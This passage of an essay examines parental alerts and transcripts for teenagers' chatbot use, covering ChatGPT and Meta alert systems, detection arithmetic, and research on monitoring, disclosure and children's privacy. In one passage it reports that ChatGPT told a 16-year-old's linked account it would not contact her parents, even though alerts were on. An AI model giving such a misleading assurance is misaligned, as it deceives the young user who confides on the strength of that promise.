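Dividing by the remaining 251 gives 0.8%, which is not a much better measure of the alerts, because the psychiatrists had decided whether the chatbot's reply should point to help. It can be right to mention a doctor to a teenager without also emailing her parents. The prompts also covered many conditions, including depression, mania, psychosis and substance use, while ChatGPT's alerts cover self-harm, disordered eating and bans for violence. A teenager who has not slept for days and is hearing voices urgently needs an adult, and none of those categories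 clearly includes her. OpenAI's choice of what to cover causes this gap, and the software might still be good at detecting what is on its list.

The larger problem is that a parent needs to hear about a crisis rather than each message in it, and a crisis can run to a hundred messages. All 450 prompts came from one account. If a real girl had sent them, her mother would have needed to know that her daughter was talking about suicide and disordered eating, and she would have received an alert about each within the hour. She would probably have wanted another alert if the danger continued, but not 251 alerts. The system therefore caught both subjects on this account, but it caught none of the dozen or more new accounts.

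Calculating a proper detection rate would require many separate cases of real danger and a count of those in which the parent received an alert in time. The company is far better placed than outsiders to collect this data. In August, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one when it should have.

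### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Without real figures, we can use invented ones to show how the parts of such a system affect one another. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 0.2% of them, or 2,000, are in acute danger in a given month. Suppose also that the software flags 80% of those in danger and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest.

| | In danger | Not in danger | Share of alerts that are right |
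|---|---|---|---|
| All teenagers | 2,000 | 998,000 | |
| Flagged by the software | 1,600 | 4,990 | 24% |
| Still flagged after human review | 1,520 | 499 | 75% |
| No alert sent | 480 | 997,501 | |

Although the software in this example is rather good, about three in four of its alerts would be false alarms if it sent them by itself. Teenagers who are not in danger outnumber those who are by 499 to one, so even a tiny error rate in the larger group produces thousands of false alarms. If the danger were ten times rarer, only 3% of alerts would be correct.

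Human reviewers help a great deal. If they discard 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones, as assumed in the table, three in four of the remaining alerts are right. But reviewers see only what the software flags, so they cannot help the 400 teenagers it misses. They also misjudge 80 real cases, so 480 teenagers go without an alert. Torney raised this point about OpenAI's promise of human review, asking Engadget whether anyone should trust the classifiers that decide what the reviewers see.

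Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, doubted in the same article that OpenAI had hired enough people to review each case properly. He wanted to know how many chats it flags, how many reviewers it has and how long they spend. On the invented figures, the software flags 6,590 teenagers a month for every million. Reviewing each case for ten minutes would take about 1,100 hours, the work of roughly seven full-time staff. A large company can afford that, though keeping to one hour through the night and in dozens of languages would take more people. Torney also pointed out that teenagers in different countries talk about distress differently, so a reviewer who knows the words may still misread their meaning.

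This assumes that every teenager has a linked account. If only one in ten did, the same system would alert the parents of 152 of the 2,000 teenagers in danger, and better software could raise that to 200 at most. Golin told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents do not use oversight tools, partly because companies make them hard to find and use. If he is right, unlinked accounts cause many more missed cases than software errors do.

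### Meta's alerts

Meta's first alerts, announced in February in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), notify supervising parents if a teenager tries several times within a short period to search Instagram for terms about suicide or self-harm. Parents receive the alert in the app and by email, text message or WhatsApp, depending on what contact details Meta has. These alerts have been available worldwide since 13 August. On 29 October, Bell's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026) reported that Meta was extending them to Facebook. The alerts now cover Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026).

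Meta introduced alerts about conversations with its Meta AI assistant in July. A dedicated AI system looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person checks every conversation it flags before an alert goes out, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026). The alerts started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of 2026. In Australia they cover only users aged 16 and 17, according to Capital Brief's *Meta rolls out self-harm alerts for teen accounts*. The parent does not see the teenager's exact message but gets expert advice on how to raise the subject (The Next Web, 2026).

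Meta sends a search alert only after a few searches, because one search for "suicide" might be for a school essay or about a singer in the news. A conversation contains more evidence than a search, so a single message can be enough to trigger an alert. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta's policy is to alert the parent, and it accepts that some alerts will be false alarms. It says it consulted parents and experts about which conversations warrant an alert.

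The invented figures give some idea of how many more false alarms this caution causes. Suppose that reviewers who forward ambiguous cases to parents throw out only half of the false alarms and 1% of the true ones. Parents then receive 1,584 true alerts and 2,495 false ones. Compared with the stricter reviewers, 64 more teenagers in danger get help and 1,996 more families are frightened by a false alarm, or about 31 families for each teenager. Many parents would accept that ratio when the danger is suicide. They might accept it less readily after a third false alarm, and Meta wrote in February that unnecessary notifications could make the alerts less useful overall.

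Meta says it uses human reviewers while it continues to improve its detection, which suggests that the human check may not be permanent. In the first example, removing the reviewers would reduce the share of alerts that are correct from 75% to 24%.

Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. This could help a teenager with no supervising parent, though a police visit is a much more drastic response than an email to a parent.

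### What a quiet phone means

How reassured a parent should be when she has switched on alerts and received none depends on what share of real cases the software catches, which she can't tell from the lack of alerts. In the first example, one teenager in 500 is in acute danger. Among those whose parents have received no alerts all month, the figure is about one in 2,080, so the lack of alerts is some reason for reassurance. If the software caught only 10% of real cases and everything else stayed the same, the figure would be about one in 550, barely lower than the rate among all teenagers.

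A lack of alerts can also mean that they aren't working. The linking delay may not have passed, or the daughter may be using an account with a false age or another chatbot. A monthly message confirming that alerts are active, with the date of the last check and a reminder of what they don't cover, would remove some of this uncertainty, though it wouldn't help with an account with a false age.

Torney and Radesky warn that alerts that fail too often or arrive too late may give parents a false sense of safety. This would do real harm if a mother stopped asking her daughter how she was because she was relying on the alerts. OpenAI says on a help page that its alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not identify every concern, but parents are more likely to remember the announcement.

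When no alert goes out, the child may still tell the parent, and the chatbot's reply can affect how likely that is. On mental-health prompts that warranted a crisis resource, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 87% of its replies before the teen launch and 94% after it. The share of replies naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%.

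### What an alert should contain

An alert should give the time of the conversation, the category of danger and advice on what to do next. ChatGPT's alerts already give a category, and OpenAI advises parents to ask about immediate safety, listen without judgment and help the teenager reach someone she trusts. The alerts omit the time, which is the easiest fault to correct and perhaps the most important. In the Institute's test, one alert came three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. A father who receives that alert on Friday may think his son is in danger at that moment and call an ambulance, or wrongly connect it with a quarrel on Thursday evening.

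The Institute recommends that alerts include the time and further details of the conversation, but doesn't specify how much detail. Quoting the worst message would help a parent judge how serious it is. But it would also reveal something the teenager may not have wanted anyone in her family to read, and a single message without its context can mislead as badly as a topic label. It would be better to add the reviewer's own judgment. If Meta sends alerts in ambiguous cases, it could mark them as ambiguous, so the parent would know to start by asking the teenager about it.

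In the nine-minute conversation about Maya, the girl's passing question about skipping lunch would most likely produce no alert, but a cautious reviewer might pass it on. An alert telling her mother only that she had discussed behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating would be accurate, but it would probably cause needless fear. The alert would be much more useful if it added that the conversation took place on Tuesday at about eleven and was mainly about a friend, and that the reviewer was unsure whether the girl meant to skip meals herself. These details would disclose slightly more, but they would protect the girl from a worse suspicion.

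### Whether to tell the teenager first

There is little to say against telling a teenager that alerts exist, which is different from telling her that one is about to go out. Meta notified both parents and teenagers in supervised accounts before its search alerts began. ChatGPT requires the teenager to accept an invitation to link accounts, but the chatbot can later contradict that invitation. On a linked account registered to a 16-year-old, with alerts turned on, ChatGPT told the Institute's testers that it would not contact the teenager's parents. This may be literally true, since OpenAI's staff would contact them, but a 16-year-old is unlikely to understand it that way. If she confided in the chatbot because of that promise and her mother then received an alert, she would have good reason to feel tricked.

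Warning her about a particular alert is more difficult, but it would let her go to her mother first and explain in her own words, which might make the conversation go better. She could also tell the reviewer that she had been writing a story, which would prevent some false alarms. And she might fear the alert for a reason no reviewer could know. One of the Institute's four invented teenagers lived with an abusive father after her mother's death, so an alert about her would presumably have gone to him.

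The argument against warning her is that it takes time and reaches her when she may be least able to use the warning well. She might unlink the accounts, leave the house or act sooner than she had planned. A reviewer who has read only a few messages would struggle to predict which.

In most cases, it seems sensible to send the teenager and the parent the same alert at the same time, so that she knows exactly what the parent has read. If the reviewers see signs of immediate danger, the parent should hear first. If there is no hurry, as with a pattern of skipped meals over several weeks, the teenager could have a day to raise it herself before the alert goes out. That would mean giving up the one-hour target for such cases. OpenAI would also have to prevent her from cancelling the pending alert by unlinking her account during that day.

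## What parents ask to see and how monitoring affects trust

In interviews, Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 examples of children's conversations with a chatbot and asked what they would want to see. Twenty wanted an alert about anything concerning, 13 wanted the full transcript to read afterwards, and eight wanted a summary. One parent wanted to be there whenever the child used the chatbot, and another preferred to check in from time to time.

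Parents could ask for more than one of these. At least nine of the 24 must have wanted both alerts and transcripts, because 20 and 13 add up to 33. They often described the transcript as an addition to the alert. From an alert, a mother would know when to look, and the transcript would then help her work out what her child had meant. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant offer parents alerts without transcripts.

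### Twelve invented exchanges

The researchers had a language model write short exchanges between a child and a chatbot, and cut them down to 66 distinct ones. Four other parents then rated how realistic each one was and how much it would worry them. The researchers kept 12 that the raters found realistic but mostly disagreed about. In one, a child asks how to start a small fire in his room without getting caught. In others, a child wants to get only perfect marks, asks what happens if the stove stays on, or types "I love you". The chatbot mostly behaves well, for example by refusing to help with the fire and discouraging a child from lying about his age.

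Parents worried most about the child's intentions. Twenty of the 24 raised the possibility that the child meant harm, while 13 complained that the chatbot had missed the point of the question. One parent, after reading a request for a cruel joke to use on a schoolmate, wanted to know what state of mind had led to it. Many of the 20 parents who asked for alerts therefore had in mind something much broader than today's products offer. For example, a request for a cruel joke would not trigger a ChatGPT alert. Alerts that covered cruel jokes, hacking and lies about age would go off far more often, and the parents did not have to say how many a week they would tolerate.

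What parents wanted to see depended more on the child than on the conversation. Transcripts were a more common request among parents of younger children, while parents of older children leaned towards alerts. Each parent tended to want the same kind of access across conversations, even if they wanted the chatbot to refuse in one and explain in another. One parent expected to monitor a younger son differently because his personality was different. This suggests that a family could choose one setting for each child and revise it every year or so, rather than decide topic by topic. The sample is too small to show at what age the setting should change, since only six of the parents had a child aged 13 to 15 and six had one aged 16 to 18.

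Few parents raised their children's privacy as a concern in itself. Some expected to read less of the conversations as the child grew, so that a teenager could ask for help with something sensitive without fearing that a parent would read it. Others said that safety came first. Ten wanted the chatbot to send the child to a parent or the family for guidance, so the family would hear about the matter from the child.

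The study has several limits. Driscoll and colleagues did not ask any children, though they acknowledge that children are the ones who live with the result. Each exchange consisted of one question and one answer. This was a sensible choice, because longer dialogues in a pilot took parents three to five times as long to assess and raised much the same concerns. But it also made transcripts look easy to review, since a parent can read one question and one answer in under a minute. Parents might feel differently about a month of nightly conversations. The examples may also have raised worries that parents would not have had at home. Among the 21 parents whose children had used a chatbot, 11 had monitored or adjusted that use and ten had not.

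### What parents notice

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Mohi and colleagues (2025) showed parents and experts in child development real conversations between young people and AI companions. Participants favoured monitoring that takes account of context and fits the family's values. Parents tended to treat a single event, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious remark, as high risk, while the experts looked for patterns over time. Alerts therefore suit the way parents judge risk, but an expert would want something closer to a record of several weeks.

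A larger study, *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026), compared what parents and teenagers write online unprompted by researchers. It used 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, 1,489 from forums for teenagers and 139 from forums for parents. Posts about general chatbots were included if someone used the chatbot for company or comfort. The researchers checked a language model's sorting against their own on a sample of posts, then used the model to sort all of them.

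| Subject of the post | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues explain the pattern by what a parent can see from outside. Parents can notice hours of late-night use without reading anything, so they worry about dependence almost as often as teenagers do. Sexual messages stand out when a parent scans a log, but a girl's complaints to a chatbot about her friends read like any other conversation. If this is right, even a full transcript may not inform a parent, because one who skims 30 pages for sexual messages will miss that the child is lonely.

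The parents' own strategies fit this account. They described limiting or blocking access in 39% of their posts, supervising (mostly by reading logs) in 37%, and talking to the child about rules or risks in 32%. Only 3% of posts described using the AI with the child. One parent knew that their daughter was deleting her chats.

These percentages describe posts rather than families. Parents usually post because they have found something alarming, which inflates their figures for risk. The teenagers were not the children of those parents, and some of the parents were writing about much younger children. Agreement between the language model and the human coders was only moderate on which posts described emotional support as a benefit. The gap between 27% and 5% on that measure is probably too large for coding errors to explain, but differences in who posts could explain a good part of it.

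### What young people themselves would accept

A guardian view affects teenagers most, but their opinions of it are harder to find than their parents'. Driscoll and colleagues left the question to future research and suggested comparing how children feel about constant monitoring and about alerts. Only 1.5% of the Reddit posts from teenagers' forums mentioned data collection or privacy as a risk. Some posters feared that chat logs would become public, or noted that a chatbot used as a therapist isn't bound by confidentiality. The low figure is weak evidence of what teenagers would accept, since most people don't volunteer opinions about a rule nobody has asked them about.

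*Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?* reports a survey on parental monitoring in general. In it, 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17 compared their own parents with a "good parent" in areas such as telephone use, health and money. Depending on the area, 5.5% to 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more, and 8.5% to 23.8% thought they should monitor them less. These figures imply that at least half wanted no change in each area.

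The adolescents were more tolerant of monitoring than adults might expect, but they were judging the monitoring they already had, which for most of them would not have included anyone reading a private conversation. The ones who wanted more monitoring also told their parents less and took more risks. They may have felt neglected, or known they were in trouble and wished someone would notice. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it collected all its answers at one time. Either way, a teenager who wants more oversight may be among those who most need it, and a product could let her ask for it.

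Who is told also matters. In *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self-Disclosure Across Different Confidants*, adolescents disclosed distressing subjects most to their mothers, then to friends, psychologists and fathers. A warm relationship and an occasion to talk, such as time spent together, helped them disclose. The ranking comes from only 12 adolescents and could easily change in a larger group. Still, letting a 15-year-old name in advance the adult she would want told first might modestly improve an alert system.

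### Where parents' knowledge comes from

Parents usually monitor their children to know what is going on. For decades, psychologists reported that closely monitored teenagers got into less trouble, and concluded that parents should keep closer track of their children. But Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, found that the questionnaires had typically measured how much parents knew about their children's lives, without measuring how they had come to know it. A parent could therefore score high on monitoring just because their child told them a lot.

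Stattin and Kerr studied 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents, and measured each source of the parents' knowledge separately. Parents learned mainly from what their children chose to tell them, and much less from their own efforts to find out. The study measured everything at one point in time, so it could not show that talking led to better behaviour. Children who behave well may talk more because they have less to hide.

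Later work has largely supported the finding about where parents' knowledge comes from. In a newer Swedish group, described in *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence*, disclosure by the teenager was again the strongest predictor of what parents knew. Rules were somewhat associated with parents' knowledge, and asking questions was less so. For teenagers with an adventurous temperament or a poor relationship with their parents, questions were sometimes associated with worse outcomes. Parents also often overestimated how much they knew.

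*Associations of Parental Monitoring and Behavioral Control with Substance Use in Adolescents* (2026) combines 571 studies with about two million participants. The overall correlation between monitoring or control and substance use was −0.16, so one statistically accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The correlation was strongest in studies that measured parents' knowledge or children's disclosure, and weakest in those that measured how much parents asked. In studies that followed families over time, monitoring and substance use predicted each other equally weakly, at −0.08. Teenagers whose parents monitored them more later drank or used drugs slightly less, and teenagers who drank or used drugs more were later monitored slightly less. So part of the apparent benefit of monitoring may come from parents losing track of, or giving up on, teenagers who already drink or use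 drugs.

Disclosure and behaviour seem to affect each other too. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* compares each teenager with his own usual level rather than with other teenagers. When a teenager told his parents more than usual, his delinquency later fell, and when his delinquency fell, he later told them more. An earlier study that made the same kind of comparison found no such link, so the result is not settled.

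*A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* (Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries from age 13 to 16. Parents' questions predicted more disclosure when the measure counted only what teenagers volunteered, but not when it also counted how much they kept secret. Perhaps questions bring out more of what teenagers are willing to tell without reducing what they hide. Manipulative control, such as making a child feel guilty or withdrawing affection, predicted that adolescents would feel overcontrolled, and those who felt overcontrolled disclosed less. Selçuk and colleagues also cite earlier findings that questions work better when teenagers don't experience them as intrusive.

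This supports Meta's advice that parents treat a list of topics as a reason to start a conversation, but the support is weaker than it looks because none of these studies tested questions based on a machine's report. "How was your day?" and "I noticed you've been looking into relationships lately" may get very different answers.

### Monitoring that works without telling parents anything

In *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues (2025) accept that most of what parents know comes from what their children tell them, but argue that monitoring can also have effects that don't depend on what parents learn. They give the example of a parent who switches on location tracking and never opens the app. The parent learns nothing, but the teenager may stay away from certain places because the parent could look.

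Three studies tested how much of the association between monitoring and teenagers' behaviour is explained by parents' knowledge. Where a share could be calculated, it ranged from 6% to 34%. Only one measured monitoring first, knowledge second and behaviour third, as a proper test requires. In that study, of 780 rural families, knowledge accounted for 15% of the association with substance use and 34% of the association with delinquency.

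Those percentages leave out results in which the two routes pointed in opposite directions. In one of the three studies, with nearly 4,000 American high-school students, parents who monitored more also knew more, and students whose parents knew more had lower substance use. But with knowledge held constant, students whose parents monitored them more had slightly higher substance use. This is more likely to be because parents watch more closely once they suspect something than because monitoring leads to substance use. One parent in Berkane and colleagues' study searched a child's phone after an incident of self-harm and found a companion app. In a survey, that family would have added to the correlation between monitoring and distress, although the distress came first.

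The location-tracking example also applies to chatbots. If the 15-year-old knows that her mother can read everything, she may not ask the chatbot how much vodka her friends can safely drink, or tell it that she feels hopeless. Her mother would then learn about neither, even if she read the transcript every night. Parents who track a child's location mostly want to deter the visit, but monitoring a chatbot can also deter conversations that a parent would want the child to have.

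### Snooping and secrecy

Parents can also snoop, which means monitoring a teenager without her knowledge, for example by reading her phone while she is asleep. Hawk, Becht and Branje (2015), in *"Snooping" as a Distinct Parental Monitoring Strategy*, found in three studies that parents snoop less often than they ask questions or set rules, but that snooping is a stronger sign of problems in the teenager and the family. The snooping may have damaged the family, or the parents may have snooped because things were already going wrong.

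*I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (Hawk and colleagues, 2013) followed 497 Dutch adolescents, aged 13 on average at the start, and both their parents for three years. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, both parents reported knowing less about them a year later. An increase in the adolescents' secrecy helped explain the drop for mothers but not for fathers. If the prying caused the secrecy, it reduced what these mothers knew about their children.

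But this result compares families with each other, and families differ in many ways. Suppose two teenagers rate their parents' prying and their own secrecy from 1 to 10, three times in a year.

| | January | May | September | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm family: prying | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Calm family: secrecy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tense family: prying | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Tense family: secrecy | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

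A tense family may have more prying and more secrecy than a calm one, even if secrecy falls in each family as prying rises. Comparing the two families would then suggest that prying and secrecy rise together, the opposite of what happens within each. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A parent wondering whether to pry less needs to know what happens within one family, so a comparison between families can mislead her.

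Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues found this reversal in real data in *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*. They questioned 244 Dutch adolescents three times, three months apart. In a standard analysis, adolescents who felt more invaded became slightly more secretive, which matched the earlier finding. They then separated stable differences between adolescents from changes within each one. Between adolescents, feeling invaded and being secretive were still strongly correlated (0.65). But when adolescents became more secretive than usual, they later felt less invaded, and feeling invaded did not predict more secrecy. Dietvorst and colleagues think secrecy may help teenagers win back some privacy.

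*Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents* (Peng, Hawk and Wang, 2023) used the same kind of analysis and found the opposite. It surveyed 289 Chinese adolescents every six months for a year. When they felt more invaded than usual, they later told their parents less and kept more secrets, and neither change affected how invaded they felt afterwards. The different intervals may explain some of the disagreement, since resentment might take more than three months to show. The countries differ too, though one might have expected Dutch teenagers to react more sharply than Chinese ones. Both samples are small, and only 183 of the Dutch adolescents answered in each of the second and third rounds.

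Secrecy is therefore clearly more common in families where teenagers feel their parents pry. It is much less certain that prying makes a particular teenager more secretive. The Chinese study suggests that it does, but the Dutch study doesn't support this. Neither study randomly assigned parents to pry or hold back, so something else that changed at the same time, such as a new boyfriend, could have affected both the prying and the secrecy.

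These over-time studies also measured how invaded adolescents felt rather than what their parents did. Dietvorst and colleagues asked whether parents were "always nosing into my business". A mother who secretly reads her daughter's messages for a year might get a low score, while one who asks three friendly questions every evening might get a high one. The research can't show what undiscovered snooping does to a family. It is more relevant to what happens after a teenager finds out. With a guardian view, she usually would find out, either from the settings or because her mother knows something the teenager never told her.

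### What carries over to chatbots

Most of this research concerns where teenagers go in the evening, whom they see and what they do there. A parent can learn such things from a neighbour or another child's mother, but a conversation with a chatbot may contain things that nobody else knows. One teenager in Berkane and colleagues' study confided in ChatGPT and told parents and friends nothing.

This strengthens the case for reading in one respect. Stattin and Kerr found that parents learned little from their own efforts, but those parents had no written record of their children's private thoughts. A mother could learn more from ten minutes with a transcript than from a year of questions, including things her child might never volunteer. In the parents' posts, one parent described finding encouragement towards suicide in a daughter's chat history, and another reported that a chatbot had given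 a child ways to hide an eating disorder.

The harm may be greater for the same reason. A girl who finds that her mother has tracked her phone loses some freedom of movement. If she finds that her mother has read months of confidences, she may feel that she has nowhere left to confide, and she may tell her mother less from then on. Parents learn most of what they know from what their children tell them, so the mother could end up knowing less overall, even with the transcript. The studies of phones and evenings out don't show how often this would happen.

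Some parents in the Reddit posts also feared that a child with ChatGPT would take problems to it instead of to them, because it is always available and never refuses. If they are right, children will tell their parents less whether or not the parents monitor them. A guardian view might replace some of what parents used to hear, but it could hardly replace all of it, because a daughter who tells her mother about a quarrel also learns what her mother thinks and can talk to her again the next day.

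### Whether being read drives teenagers elsewhere

One parent in Driscoll and colleagues' study suspected that children ask a chatbot things they would hide from an adult because they expect it "will not reveal" them. If a guardian view reveals these questions, some teenagers will presumably stop asking them, delete the conversation or open an account with another service, which the view would not cover.

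This could be common. Driscoll and colleagues cite research showing that children regularly get round the time limits and filters on their phones, and other work suggesting that controls can backfire by undermining children's autonomy. The parent whose daughter was deleting her chats had a simple version of this problem. But these examples mostly concern restrictions, which give a child a reason to leave whenever she wants something they forbid. An alert that never goes off gives her much less reason to leave than a page her mother reads every Sunday.

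The provider can see whether a teenager uses its chatbot less after her parent links the accounts, but not whether she has moved to another service or started going to bed earlier. To find out, researchers could recruit families, randomly assign the parents to receive transcripts, topic lists or alerts, and ask the teenagers in confidence which services they use and how much they tell their parents. Transcripts would have made teenagers look safer while leaving parents less informed if the teenagers in that group had fewer worrying conversations on record but used more services in secret and told their parents less.

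Age probably makes a large difference. A 7-year-old with a talking toy can't easily find another one, and may not mind her father reading what she told it. A 15-year-old can open an account on a different chatbot in a few minutes. Parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study were also less likely to want a transcript of a 15-year-old's conversations. For teenagers, the access that parents tend to prefer may therefore also give the child the least reason to switch to another chatbot. Driscoll and colleagues would go a little further and make privacy the default, with parents able to see more for a stated purpose and a limited time.

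## The case for a child's privacy from parents

Research on families can show what tends to happen when parents monitor a child, but not whether they should. If the 15-year-old's mother read her chats every night for a year, the girl never found out, and neither of them behaved any differently, a survey would probably record no harm. But the mother might still have wronged her daughter. Mathiesen (2013) argues in *The Internet, children, and privacy* that parents ought not to monitor which sites their children visit, what messages they receive or what they post, because children have a right to privacy from their parents.

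She accepts that a more serious obligation can outweigh a child's right to privacy. She considers it a moral right and doesn't want the law to enforce it, because a law against parents' intrusions would probably do more harm than good. People who doubt that children have rights can read her argument as one about what parents owe their children.

### Privacy, data protection and secrecy

A child has privacy from a parent in a conversation if the parent learns what was said only when the child chooses to tell. Data protection limits what a company may collect, how long it may keep it and what it may do with it. A child can have either without the other. A toy maker that sends the parent a transcript and then deletes its own copy protects the child's data well but gives her no privacy from her parent. A chatbot company that shows parents nothing but trains its next model on her chats gives her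 that privacy while protecting her data poorly.

Lawmakers often treat a parent's control over a child's data as if it were the child's privacy. Citron and Waldman (2025), in *Rethinking Youth Privacy*, call this the parental control model. They argue that it fails because no parent can meaningfully limit what companies collect, and because parents who monitor their children take away privacy that the children need. *Policing Children's Data* (2025) finds that parents are also the main people who consent when police obtain children's messages, photographs and search histories.

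Privacy also differs from secrecy, because keeping a secret means hiding something, while privacy depends on other people not finding things out. A boy who shuts the bathroom door has privacy, but everyone knows what he is doing, so it is no secret. A girl whose father reads all her chats can still keep a secret by not typing it, even though she has no privacy in them. So a child who wants her parents to leave her chats alone may have nothing to hide.

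Safety alerts complicate the definition, because software reads every message even if no person does. *Algorithmic Parenting* (Haber and Harel Ben Shahar, 2021) asks whether that alone invades a child's privacy, but leaves the question open. On the definition used here, the girl keeps her privacy from her mother until an alert goes out. What the company's software does with her messages before then is a data protection issue.

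### Learning to judge for herself

The argument from development has four steps:

1. Adults have to decide for themselves whom to trust, what to believe and which risks to take.
2. People learn to decide well partly by making their own decisions and living with the results.
3. A child who knows that a parent is watching will often choose what the parent would approve of.
4. A child therefore needs to make some decisions that no parent watches, and more of them as she grows.

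Rooney (2010), in *Trusting children*, gives the example of school canteens that replace cash with smartcards, which let parents see what a child buys. A child with cash may waste it, but Rooney thinks the skill and confidence the child gains may be worth more than the money. A chatbot offers similar practice. The 15-year-old can try out an opinion her parents would dislike, or decide for herself whether the chatbot's advice about Maya is any good.

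The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* that adults can violate some of a child's rights before the child is able to use them. They can do this by closing off a later choice, such as that of a career or a religion. Feinberg was writing about upbringing and schooling, but the idea extends to surveillance. A boy who knows that his father reads his chats may never ask about a faith his father despises.

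The philosopher Claudia Mills objected that no upbringing can keep every future open, since encouraging a child in one direction always closes off others. Feinberg's idea can also support monitoring, because a child who dies or becomes addicted loses far more possible futures than one who doesn't ask an awkward question because a parent might see it. His idea is a good reason to care about what monitoring deters children from doing, but it can't determine how much monitoring is right.

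The strongest objection to the argument from development is that people learn from mistakes only if they notice them. A child who wastes her lunch money soon goes hungry, but a child who believes a chatbot's false claim may never find out it was false. Learner drivers practise with an instructor for much the same reason: they may not notice their own mistakes. One reply is that a supervisor can choose to watch only for danger. A lifeguard lets children swim badly, steps in if one is drowning, and doesn't tell their parents what they shouted to each other. This favours alerting parents to danger over giving them transcripts, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone who watches only for danger won't correct a child's other mistakes. A child also needs someone to show her how to check what a chatbot tells her, which a parent can do by sometimes using it with her.

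### Being trusted

Rooney distinguishes two ways of trusting a child. An adult may rely on her, for example to keep a promise, or may express confidence in her for the child's benefit, as when a parent says, "I trust you to climb that tree safely." Children become trustworthy partly because people trust them in this second way. But trusting someone means accepting the risk that she will let you down, and a parent who checks everything is trying to avoid that risk. Constant checking therefore takes away the child's chance to show that she would behave well unwatched. In one of Rooney's examples, a child stays out of the swimming pool area because he would set off an alarm, so nobody learns whether they can trust him near water.

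According to this argument, checking both expresses distrust and causes it. The evidence that it causes distrust is mixed, since the Dutch and Chinese studies of prying and secrecy had conflicting results. *Children's critical evaluation of parental mediation* provides some support. It draws on research in nine European countries and lists the fear of losing a parent's trust among the reasons children don't confide.

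With an AI, however, a mother may trust her daughter completely and distrust only the chatbot, just as a parent can check the brakes on her daughter's bicycle without accusing her of anything. Rooney's discussion of cameras in classrooms suggests why the daughter may still mind. Pupils can't tell whether the school suspects them, their teacher or an intruder, so the camera may make everyone uneasy. A transcript is similarly ambiguous because it contains the girl's confidences as well as the chatbot's mistakes, and she may reasonably doubt that her mother will skip the confidences. If the mother is worried only about the chatbot, she should ask to see less than the transcript.

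Secret monitoring damages trust more than open monitoring does, because the parent also deceives the child. Rooney accepts that open monitoring can leave room for trust if it responds to a real risk and involves the children. She suggests that a school could first look at what pupils do online as a group, discuss any serious risks with them, and consider monitoring an individual pupil only after trying everything else. Looking at group activity wouldn't keep a child anonymous within a family, but parents can still talk to the child before they read anything.

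### What a child is owed now

The argument from present interests is that everyone has an interest in deciding who knows about their thoughts, their body and their close relationships. A 14-year-old already has all of these and cares who knows about them. Someone who reads about them without her agreement therefore harms that interest now, whatever the effect on her later life, and needs a good reason to do so. This explains why it would seem wrong to read the diary of a 14-year-old with a terminal illness, even though the argument from development, which treats privacy as preparation for adulthood, offers her little protection.

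Citron and Waldman call this interest intimate privacy, and include health and sexuality in it. Chats with an AI can expose a lot of this intimate information. Mathiesen notes that companies would have no reason to spend large sums collecting people's internet searches if those searches revealed nothing about what people believe or intend. The 15-year-old's nightly conversations reveal more than her searches do.

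One objection is that parents routinely override children's wishes. They impose bedtimes and vaccinations, and even people who oppose compulsory helmets for adult motorcyclists may support them for minors. It isn't clear why a child's wish for privacy should count for more than her wish to stay up late. One answer is that a helmet protects the child on every ride, whereas a parent who reads a year of chats will mostly find things that call for no action. Mathiesen also points out that overriding someone's choice counts as paternalism only if it is done for that person's own good, so a father who reads his son's chats mainly to calm his own nerves needs a different justification.

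This answer is a good argument against parents routinely reading a child's chats, but it does not apply to a mother who opens the chat history after finding a draft of a suicide note. Mathiesen could accept that exception, because the right she defends can be outweighed.

### The case for watching

Parents are responsible for a child who can't always protect herself, and they can't protect her from a danger they don't know about. The makers of an AI are still discovering its faults, and it talks to the child when her parents are not there. Parents therefore need some way of knowing what it does.

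Reading a child's chats seems so intrusive partly because a chatbot is compared to a friend or a diary, but it is also an imperfect match for either. A friend has privacy of her own, and parents can usually find out who she is. Unlike a diary, a chatbot replies. It also remembers what the child says, and the company can change how it behaves overnight. A parent who would never open a child's diary might therefore reasonably want to inspect the chats.

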